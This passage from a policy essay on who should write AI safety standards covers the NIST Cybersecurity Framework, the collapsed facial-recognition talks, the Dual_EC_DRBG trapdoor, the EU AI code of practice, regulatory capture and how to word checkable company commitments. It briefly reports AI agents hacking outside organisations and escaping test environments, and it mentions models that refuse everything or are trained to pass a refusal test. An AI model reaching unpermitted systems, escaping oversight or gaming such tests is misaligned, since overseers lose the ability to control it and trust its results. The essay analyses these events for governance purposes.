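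| 200 | 7 percentage points | 20% |
| 400 | 5 percentage points | 2% |

A committee that settles on 50 volunteers in effect decides to let through about seven in ten models as dangerous as this one, perhaps without ever discussing it. The 5% convention is also a choice about values, because it protects developers by limiting how often a harmless model fails but doesn't limit how often a dangerous one passes.

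An official can make the choice explicit by asking, "How much danger could a model add and still pass, and how often would that happen?" A statistician can answer that in an afternoon. A minister can then decide, for example, that a model that doubles a novice's chances should pass no more than 5% of the time, and leave the statisticians to work out how many volunteers the trial needs. The minister and the statisticians will need to talk more than once, because a larger trial costs more and takes longer, and the minister should know that before choosing.

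### How NIST wrote its Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Barack Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from hackers. NIST had a year to write it and could not require anyone to use it.

NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* describes how NIST developed the framework. Two weeks after the order, NIST asked companies which security standards they already used and how well those standards worked. It received more than 270 responses and used them to plan a three-day workshop in Pittsburgh in May. Staff then published an annotated outline on 1 July, nine days before the next workshop, in San Diego. They expanded the outline into a full draft by 28 August and presented it at a workshop in Dallas in September. In October they published another version and allowed 45 days for written comments. NIST released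 version 1.0 on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

More than 3,000 people attended the workshops. After the early ones, NIST sent participants a summary of what it had heard, and they could check whether its staff had understood them. Anyone could compare one draft with the next. An official could copy nearly all of this process without knowing anything about computer security, as long as the agency's staff did.

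NIST called itself a "convener" in *Update on the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014), but it also wrote the framework. Companies supplied much of the content, and no single company or trade association controlled the text. The framework spread well beyond the people who helped write it, and in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

The subject made agreement easier, though. Banks and power companies lose money when hackers get in, so they already wanted good advice. The framework also gives an organisation a way to describe and improve its security but lets it decide how much risk to accept, which avoids the hardest value choice. NIST's method seems very good for collecting sound practice that companies already have an interest in following. Five workshops would probably not have settled how dangerous an AI model can be before its developer must withhold it.

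### Why privacy groups left the facial-recognition talks

In the month NIST finished, another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), started talks on a voluntary code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Companies had much less reason to agree on this subject. NTIA invited them and privacy advocates to write the code, and ran the meetings but left the participants to agree on the text themselves.

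After 16 months, nine groups walked out. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America, according to the law firm Hunton. They had wanted the companies to accept that people should be able to walk down a public street without businesses they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. The groups said in a joint statement that they could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015).

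Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business (*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, 2015). If the talks failed, companies could carry on as before in most states.

Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the industry's trade associations argued for weaker protection than most of the leading companies already provided. Those companies turned on facial recognition only for customers who chose it, partly because of state laws. An association has to keep its most reluctant member happy, so a convenor who hears only from associations may get a worse offer than most companies would make. The NTIA could easily have asked each company in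 writing what it already did.

According to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), one industry group replied that consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and users' control over the sharing of their facial recognition data. These protections are useful, but the list omits the dispute that ended the talks, which was whether a company needs permission to identify someone.

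The remaining participants produced "best practice recommendations" a year later. Bedoya and several of the groups responded that these were "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'" (U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business*, 2016).

The NTIA could have put the question of consent on the agenda of the first meeting and asked for written positions within a month. If the companies had refused then, officials would have known they needed a law or a narrower subject, and would have saved most of the 16 months. Once every active consumer group had left, the NTIA could also have published the result under the names of its remaining supporters. Bedoya suggested calling it an "industry" process.

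### How NIST came to trust the NSA

Giving the work to an agency doesn't help if the agency can't judge what others submit. NIST learned this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random-looking numbers that computers use as encryption keys. The NSA contributed the method, first to an industry committee called X9 and then to NIST's own standard, published in 2006. The NSA helps protect American communications, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and a secret weakness in a widely used standard would make breaking into them easier.

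The method depends on two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator holds a secret number s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next secret. Whoever chooses the points can arrange for P to equal dQ, where d is a number only they know. They can then take an output and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret, which lets them predict everything it will produce afterwards. (The real method removes 16 bits from each output, so a spy has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.) Cryptographers call this kind of hidden entrance a trapdoor, and it was the NSA that chose P and Q.

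NIST learned in 2005 that whoever picked the points could have a trapdoor. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased, which should have been enough to disqualify a random-number generator. Discarding more bits from each output would have removed the bias and, as people realised later, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that. NIST added a way for companies to generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's points and would officially validate only products that included them.

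NIST advised against using the method in September 2013, days after documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. It then asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes their assessments. One of the experts, the computer scientist Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but found that NIST had believed in good faith that there wasn't one.

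Felten traced the mistake to several ordinary causes. Nobody at NIST specialised in elliptic curves at the time, and its staff had too many projects, so they concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. They also took too much of X9's text for granted. Felten observed that committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal from one strong-willed member if it "seems harmless". By the time NIST started work on its own standard, some companies had already built products to X9's version and the Defense Department was using the method, so changing it would have been awkward.

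NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves the wrong question, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to include a method that could have one. Answering the first question takes an elliptic-curve specialist, but a lawyer could have asked the second and insisted on an answer. Felten pointed out that NIST could have chosen new points in a public ceremony that proved nobody had rigged them. This would have dealt with the danger of a trapdoor even if NIST had never worked out the NSA's motives.

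There was a similar suspicion about 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures. The NSA had chosen the "seed" numbers that produced them, and NIST could not say how many seeds the NSA had tried. By trying enough seeds, the NSA could in theory have found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. In his 2014 assessment, Felten saw no evidence that the NSA had such knowledge, but he couldn't rule it out. He wrote that NIST could easily have prevented the suspicion by generating the seeds itself, in a way that the public could trust.

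The episode, often told as a warning about intelligence agencies, is also evidence against leaving standards to an industry committee. X9 had industry members with a direct interest in secure products, yet it approved the same method in 2007, after both problems were known. The Visiting Committee recommended that NIST hire more specialists, involve outside cryptographers and keep taking the NSA's advice, as long as NIST could assess that advice and reject it. An official who takes advice from an AI company needs the same ability, or access to someone who has it.

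### Independent chairs and the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. To get expert knowledge without leaving the first draft to companies or civil servants, the Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process.

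The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. One change shows how a list of risks can contain a political decision. The early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected. An appendix to the final code lists the risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. There may be good reasons to concentrate on catastrophes in a code for frontier models, but in doing so the drafters made a judgement about which risks matter most.

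The safety chapter also shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final code, though part of the drop came from merging commitments. The final code requires companies to define levels of risk and justify which ones they consider acceptable. Companies therefore make much of the central value judgment about how much risk is acceptable, though the EU AI Office can question them.

The process also had problems with independence and timing. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). The complaint was about the consultancies, not the chairs, but whoever summarises a thousand participants' comments can also influence the text. The code was due in May 2025 but came out on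 10 July, about three weeks before companies' duties under the act began.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published the code's first 26 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, whose chief executive would draft the White House accord a year later, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

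Meta's refusal to sign mattered less than it would have in Washington because the company still had to comply with the act, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) noted. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The Commission promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance some other way. This probably explains much of why companies signed, so another government shouldn't expect independent chairs to attract as many signatures without a law behind them.

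The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn in serious cases, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", and that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

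The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission was looking into the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it.

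In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the code fully. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Their complaint seems fair, because independent drafting can make a code's requirements stricter but can't show whether a company has met them.

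### The late European standards

The EU used a more traditional arrangement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, to write the detailed standards. These standards matter more than ordinary guidance because the law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the requirements that standard covers.

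*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the joint committee on AI, which was writing the standards, represented companies or consultancies. Another 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to a summary of the findings in *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. High fees and the time committee work takes make it hard for smaller organisations to participate.

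These percentages measure who participates, which isn't quite the same as who decides. National standards bodies cast the formal votes on European standards, and a consultant may know a great deal and have no client in the dispute. Still, a committee whose members mostly work for industry will tend to see what a requirement costs companies more clearly than how it benefits a rejected job applicant.

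Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether a process with no public minutes or list of participants, and with extensive confidentiality rules, allowed for democratic control. In *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission replied that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations, and that CEN and CENELEC have a mandatory code of conduct, which participants are reminded of at the start of each meeting. The code and reminders may well improve behaviour inside the meetings, but they don't let outsiders see who attended or what they argued for.

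The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The standards also missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and companies complained that they couldn't prepare for rules whose details didn't exist. The EU then postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave the EU more time. People who want stricter rules can also object to it, because a private committee's missed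 deadline helped delay a law that an elected parliament had passed.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a general reform of European standard-setting. It hopes to cut the average time it takes to write a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The reform would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", which are official requirements used when a standard isn't ready. Four years would still be far too long for a test of frontier models, given that ChatGPT was less than four years old when the proposal came out.

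### The case for letting industry draft

Despite these cases, companies should help write standards, because they have knowledge that governments badly need. Their engineers know which safeguards fail, how much a test costs to run and how a model behaves when someone gives it better tools. Some of this is unpublished. Dual_EC_DRBG got into NIST's standard partly because NIST didn't have a specialist in the right branch of mathematics, and an agency that shut out AI developers would lack similar expertise for almost every chapter of its standard.

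Companies are also faster. A developer can change its own testing rules the same week its staff discover a new way to get round a safety filter. NIST's framework took a year, which people generally consider quick. A public drafter who insists on perfect process could publish an excellent standard after the models it covers have gone out of use.

A standard improves safety only if people follow it, and engineers are more likely to follow one that fits the way they work. NIST began its framework by asking companies what they already did, which is one reason companies could use the result. Felten argues that in cryptography, the government and everyone else are both worse off if they use different standards, because government agencies can't buy ordinary products and the two sets of systems don't work well together. A company that operates in many countries can also spread a good test faster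 than any one government can.

Public bodies and academics have interests too. The NSA had a motive to weaken a standard, and academics may want funding or a role for their favourite method. A company's interest is at least obvious, and its rivals and customers may suffer if the standard is bad.

These arguments are strongest for the parts of a standard that describe how to measure a model. Companies should probably write the first draft of many test procedures, since a civil servant working alone would produce something unusable. The arguments are much weaker for setting the passing score. Knowing how to measure a model's ability to help a terrorist doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much help is tolerable, and a company that loses money when its model fails has a reason to prefer a lenient score.

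A government can use outside expertise and still make the final decision itself, as cryptography shows. NIST held an open competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of today's internet traffic. Anyone could submit a design, researchers spent years publicly trying to break the candidates, and NIST picked a design by two Belgian cryptographers. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the reviewers after Dual_EC_DRBG, called it a "prime example" of an open process. A government could choose AI tests in a similar way, by inviting companies and universities to submit methods and then paying independent teams to look for dangerous models that pass them. The process would have to move faster than it did for encryption, perhaps with a contest every six months.

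### Safeguards for any arrangement

A public body should control the final text, even if companies supply most of the words. The official who edits the text needs authority to leave a proposal out, and a technical adviser with no stake in the proposal who can say when to use that authority. An editor doesn't always have this authority. NIST provided the editor for X9's random-number standard, but the editor's job was to put in what the committee's members wanted.

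Voting rules can stop the largest group from winning by numbers alone. Companies and consultancies have about 79 of the 143 members of the European AI committee. If members voted individually and a simple majority were enough, that group could approve any text it agreed on. If a text also needed a majority of the 23 academics and of the 13 civil society members, at least 12 academics and seven civil society members would have to support it. The government would probably need to pay for some participants' travel and time to make this work. The rule would also let seven civil society members block a standard, so the convenor would need a plan for deadlock.

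The drafter should publish the reasons for each important number. For a pass mark, this means stating who proposed it, what alternatives the drafter rejected, and how dangerous a model could be and still pass. The text should also be free to read. Felten criticised NIST for relying on private standards that people had to buy, because this discouraged outside experts from looking for mistakes.

An AI standard should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year after publication, with work on the replacement starting well before then. Otherwise a test that was hard for last year's models can become an easy way to certify this year's. Expiry won't remove an old standard from products that already use it. NIST told its reviewers that withdrawn cryptographic standards can stay in systems for a long time, so the drafter should say what users must do when the standard expires.

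Finally, the government should decide at the start what rule will apply if the standard is late. When the EU's standards were late, companies got 16 more months before the main high-risk rules applied. Even if nobody on the committee delayed on purpose, a company that dislikes a law has little reason to hurry if a missing standard postpones it. The government can reverse this incentive by publishing a simple rule on the first day that will take effect on the deadline unless the committee has finished a better one. For the biological weapons trial, the rule could require 400 volunteers in each group and government approval for any model that fails. Specialists would probably find this rule crude and expensive, and they would have until the deadline to improve on it.

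## Telling industry capture from ordinary participation

A company that helps officials write a standard or an agreement will usually try to steer the result. Often this does no harm, and sometimes it saves the officials from a mistake. But policy can end up serving an industry at the public's expense, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture. Capture and ordinary participation can look identical in a meeting, because in both a company's expert explains something to an official who knows less, and the official changes the text.

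Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, through its own "intent and action". Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule. Suppose an ideal rule would be worth 100 to the public and having no rule would be worth 0. Capture is weak if industry influence cuts the rule's value to 40, but strong if it cuts the value to −20, in which case the government should scrap or replace the rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, so an official who finds signs of it should usually try to repair a rule before abandoning it.

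### How companies influence officials

Companies can pressure officials with political donations, threats to sue or move abroad, or the prospect of a well-paid job. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and two of them independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French digital minister. O had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, but he then helped found the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

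A company can also overwhelm an agency with detail. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how much anyone can send. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how letters, meetings, technical objections and appeals pile up until agency staff can't keep up and groups with less money stop taking part. The best-funded participants then dominate the result. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody is trying to overwhelm them.

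Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that industry can capture policy through the information in its comments alone. However, it counted cited sources, and a company can overwhelm an agency with technical detail without citing anything. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which the study doesn't cover.

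Withheld information may be a bigger problem in AI than excess information. Information overload came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but "information management" came up in nine. An example is keeping quiet about training data while publicising flattering uses of a model.

Industry sometimes influences officials because they share its outlook. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators repeatedly loosened the rules for banks. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) suggests that many of these regulators sincerely thought deregulation was good for the public. According to a summary in the economics publication ProMarket, Kwak thinks regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know socially. In seven of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts worried about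 the role of status in AI policy, and one described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". None of these experts said that officials had come to identify with the AI industry.

Officials find this influence hard to notice in themselves, because the assumptions they have absorbed from industry feel like common sense. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, includes marginalising alternative views in its definition of cultural capture. One check is therefore to ask an official to state the critics' best argument. If the official can't, or can only repeat the industry's version of it, they have probably been hearing from too few people.

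Finally, companies can do officials' work for them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, draft text and political intelligence. This help can affect what legislators get done without changing their minds. A legislator who wants both stricter AI testing and faster permits for data centres, but gets expert help only with the permits, will probably get more done on permits. Mark Zuckerberg's draft of the White House Accord fits this description well, because the administration already wanted a light, voluntary agreement and the draft saved it from having to write one.

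Companies have also subsidized government more directly by helping to fund technical posts, Wei and colleagues report. A former congressional staffer told them that more technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme rules. This could mean that the staff prevented bad rules or that the industry avoided rules it didn't want, and an outsider would have to read the abandoned proposals to know which.

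### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims a policy is captured should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could show they are wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for this, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

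Proving capture takes more than showing that an industry had a motive or that it benefited, because almost any rule leaves some companies better off. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have often quoted this letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only shows what one interested person expected.

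Their best example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control which airlines could enter the US market. Even in that case, they think proof that the airlines caused the policy is still lacking.

Kwak doesn't think even bank regulation before 2008 proves capture. In 2003 a federal bank regulator received more than 2,700 letters about its plan to override state laws for national banks. Most of the letters that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept its central part. Kwak argues that many of the policies of this period later contributed to the financial crisis, but that officials had plausible arguments at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulators' decisions have too many possible causes for anyone to isolate the effect of social ties.

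Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. The standard seems right for a historian, or for a critic who wants to accuse an agency in public. It is too demanding for an official in the middle of talks, who can take precautions without first proving capture.

### What two studies of AI policy counted

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees most often named these channels of industry influence:

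| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a threat to America's lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Releasing only favourable facts about a model |

Interviews are a good way to learn about dinners and private conversations, which leave little public trace. But the numbers only count the interviews in which a channel of influence came up, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. The researchers also gave interviewees a list of channels, so some may have named ones they wouldn't have thought of unprompted. Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about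 the industry's influence.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Reuters published 75 of the articles around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Lobbying probably happens all the time without Reuters reporting it, so neither figure is a good measure of how common it is.

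The labels also depended on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list. This method is reasonable, but a different team might have arrived at a number well above or below 249.

Many of the 249 instances would also fail the Carpenter and Moss test. The list includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing privacy or copyright law. These can be serious wrongs, but a company that breaks a law hasn't necessarily changed it. The list is probably more useful to officials as a set of warning signs than as a measurement. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show causal effects on regulation, and the interviews can't show them either. To estimate an effect, a researcher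 would need something like a series of drafts with a record of who asked for each change, and ideally a similar rule that companies had less influence over.

### Weak rules or rules that keep out rivals

People who worry about capture in AI disagree about what it would produce. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none at all, and Birhane and colleagues also worry mainly about companies resisting regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture". They think an industry may find it easier to organise for this than for strict rules, because nearly every company can support lower costs, while a barrier to new competitors helps some companies and hurts others.

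The older fear is that large companies want heavy rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", and considers AI especially vulnerable to this because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge and resources. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that if sincere campaigners persuade legislators to concentrate on AI's dangers, industry lobbyists can shape the resulting rules to raise their competitors' costs.

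Some companies also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations that seem to serve the accuser's interests, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. An investor in small AI companies may be right that a rule would hurt those companies, but it also has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. This may be true for frontier developers, but a smaller company that adapts an existing model for hospitals could struggle to afford an audit. New York's law partly avoids this problem by applying its main duties only to frontier developers with large revenues.

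The same rule could leave large companies free to carry on as before and drive out smaller ones. For example, a law might require a 500-page safety report from every developer but let each one decide what counts as safe. A large company could hire people to write the report and change nothing else, while a small one might have to close. An official can check for this by asking what each of the largest companies would have to change if the draft became law. If they would have to change nothing but smaller companies would face large costs, the draft needs more work. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this kind of rule, one that makes their current practice mandatory for everyone.

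In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that creating a central AI regulator would invite capture. He thinks powerful AI companies could get it to serve their interests without any corruption, and so could groups that AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies. A medical association might, for example, ask the regulator to ban AI diagnosis on safety grounds when its members mainly fear losing patients.

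This is a good reason to watch for other interest groups, which much of the writing on AI capture neglects. It is a weaker reason to prefer private governance, because companies can capture private bodies too, and those bodies don't have to answer to a legislature as a public regulator does. Auditors depend on their clients for money, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that auditors and AI companies already attend the same events.

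### Applying the test to the White House Accord

Zuckerberg's role in drafting the accord raises an obvious suspicion of capture. The definition of capture covers regulation "in law or application", and the accord is a voluntary promise, so the charge would have to be that the accord kept the government from regulating, which would be corrosive capture.

The first step is to say what the public interest was, which is possible, though people will dispute the answer. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that statutes can serve as a guide, since elected politicians passed them, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law to compare the accord with. A critic could instead propose that the public is safer when someone outside a company can verify its control over its models and has the power to act if that control fails. That claim is specific enough for an opponent to contest, for example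 by trying to show that government access would delay urgent security fixes and do more harm than good.

The second step is harder, because it isn't clear that policy shifted in the companies' favor. They had no federal duty to hire outside auditors before the accord, and in it they at least promised to. The government's voluntary reviews of new models also continued. Senator Cruz blocked Senator Warner's stricter bill on the day of the accord. Critics can point to that, but nobody has shown that the bill would have passed without the accord.

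On the third step, there is good evidence that the industry acted, since Zuckerberg himself said that company leaders drafted the principles. The evidence about intent is much weaker. The prospect of a Democratic Congress gave the industry a reason to want a mild text in place early, but companies can want to get ahead of a law without wanting to harm the public. It is also unclear how much the draft changed the outcome, since President Trump might have signed an equally mild text written by his own staff.

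The public record therefore supports the claim that companies largely wrote the accord, but it doesn't establish capture. Stronger evidence of capture would be an earlier government draft with tougher terms and a record of which company had them removed.

There is much better evidence of a policy shift, and of companies pushing for it, in the case of the June executive order on AI testing. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly helped stop the signing of an earlier version, and the final one cut the longest review from 90 days to 30. However, OpenAI supported the order, and a critic would still have to show that the longer review was better for the public.

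### Remedies and their costs

Meeting logs are the easiest remedy. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission members in 2023 were with industry, a figure nobody could have worked out without a register. A useful log gives the date, the people present, what each company asked for and which part of the draft changed afterwards. Keeping one takes staff time, and companies may say less if they know that competitors will read it. Officials can put genuine security details in a confidential annex. Conversations that people choose to have at a dinner still won't appear in a log, and most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

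Conflict-of-interest rules require officials and advisers to declare shares, recent employers and sources of funding, and to stay out of decisions in which they have a financial stake. In the articles they studied, Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry. Four involved officials who still had a stake in a company while in office. The researchers recommend borrowing from tobacco control, where binding rules govern officials' contact with the industry.

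Strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude people who know the subject. A sensible compromise is to let a conflicted expert answer questions in writing but not draft the text or vote on it. Declarations of interest are useful only if the people reading them can recognise a conflict. An expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to do this, so an official may need to pay for training first.

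**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from joining or lobbying for a company they dealt with for some time after they leave government. They make it harder for a company to reward a helpful official with a job, but they also make government work less attractive. If an engineer earning $200,000 a year in government would otherwise leave for a $600,000 job at an AI company, a two-year ban could cost them $800,000 in pay. Few people with a choice would accept that, and the agency might be left with nobody able to test a model. It seems better to keep the ban short for technical staff and apply it only to companies whose products they reviewed, with a longer ban for the senior officials who negotiate agreements.

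**Funded places for critics** address the problem Wagner describes, in which groups drop out because they can't afford to keep up. Paying five people $1,000 a day for ten days would cost $50,000, which is very little for a national government. The bigger burden is time, because someone has to answer the critics' objections. The government could also choose critics who are unlikely to object much, or who have their own interests, such as the professional groups Ball worries about. An open call for applicants, with a published reason for each choice, would make either problem easier to spot.

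The official should involve critics before anyone writes a draft. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the very early stage may matter most, because it determines what a law will look like. The official should also limit how much anyone can submit, perhaps to ten pages with a one-page summary, so that five critics don't have to read 3,000 pages from company lawyers. A limit may leave out something important, but the official can ask for more on a particular point.

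## Checking that companies keep their commitments

Even a fair agreement does little good if companies can break it unnoticed. Officials can make that harder by wording each promise so that outsiders can check it. Some checks take technical skill that officials lack, so they must decide how far to trust the people who do them.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

A promise is much easier to check if it names an action, a date, a measure, a person responsible and a result that the company will publish. The White House Accord includes few of these details. A December statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, added deadlines. In it, the companies agreed to announce a process for controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The announcement has a deadline, but nobody has defined unexpected access or how to tell whether a control prevented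 it.

An official could rewrite the promise like this:

| Part | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|
| Act | The company will block and log any attempt by its models to reach a computer outside a written list of permitted systems, in tests and in-house use as well as in products |
| Date | The control will be running by 31 January 2027 |
| Measure | An outside tester will stage 200 attempts, and the control will stop at least 198 |
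| Person responsible | A named executive will sign a statement that the control is running, and will tell the government within 72 hours if it fails |
| Published result | By 31 March 2027 the company will publish how many staged attempts got through and how many real attempts it logged |

These numbers are invented, and a technical adviser would have to set the real ones, but the official can ask how each one affects the test. A control that lets through 3% of attempts would pass this test only about 6% of the time. If the tester staged just 20 attempts and the control had to stop them all, the same control would pass 54% of the time.

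The promise covers tests because Anthropic's models had reached other organisations' systems from test environments, as Mascellino notes. The outside tester should choose the attempts, because a company might choose easy ones.

Companies can make numerical promises about AI. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit is needed because a model that refused everything would meet the first. However, a developer could train its model to do well on similar questions without making it safer in general, and Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on quality is unknown.

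Publishing test results can also give a voluntary promise some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publishes a false result takes a legal risk that it wouldn't take by stating a vague aim. It is unclear whether this administration would use that power. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

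### What happened to the promises of 2023 and 2024

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

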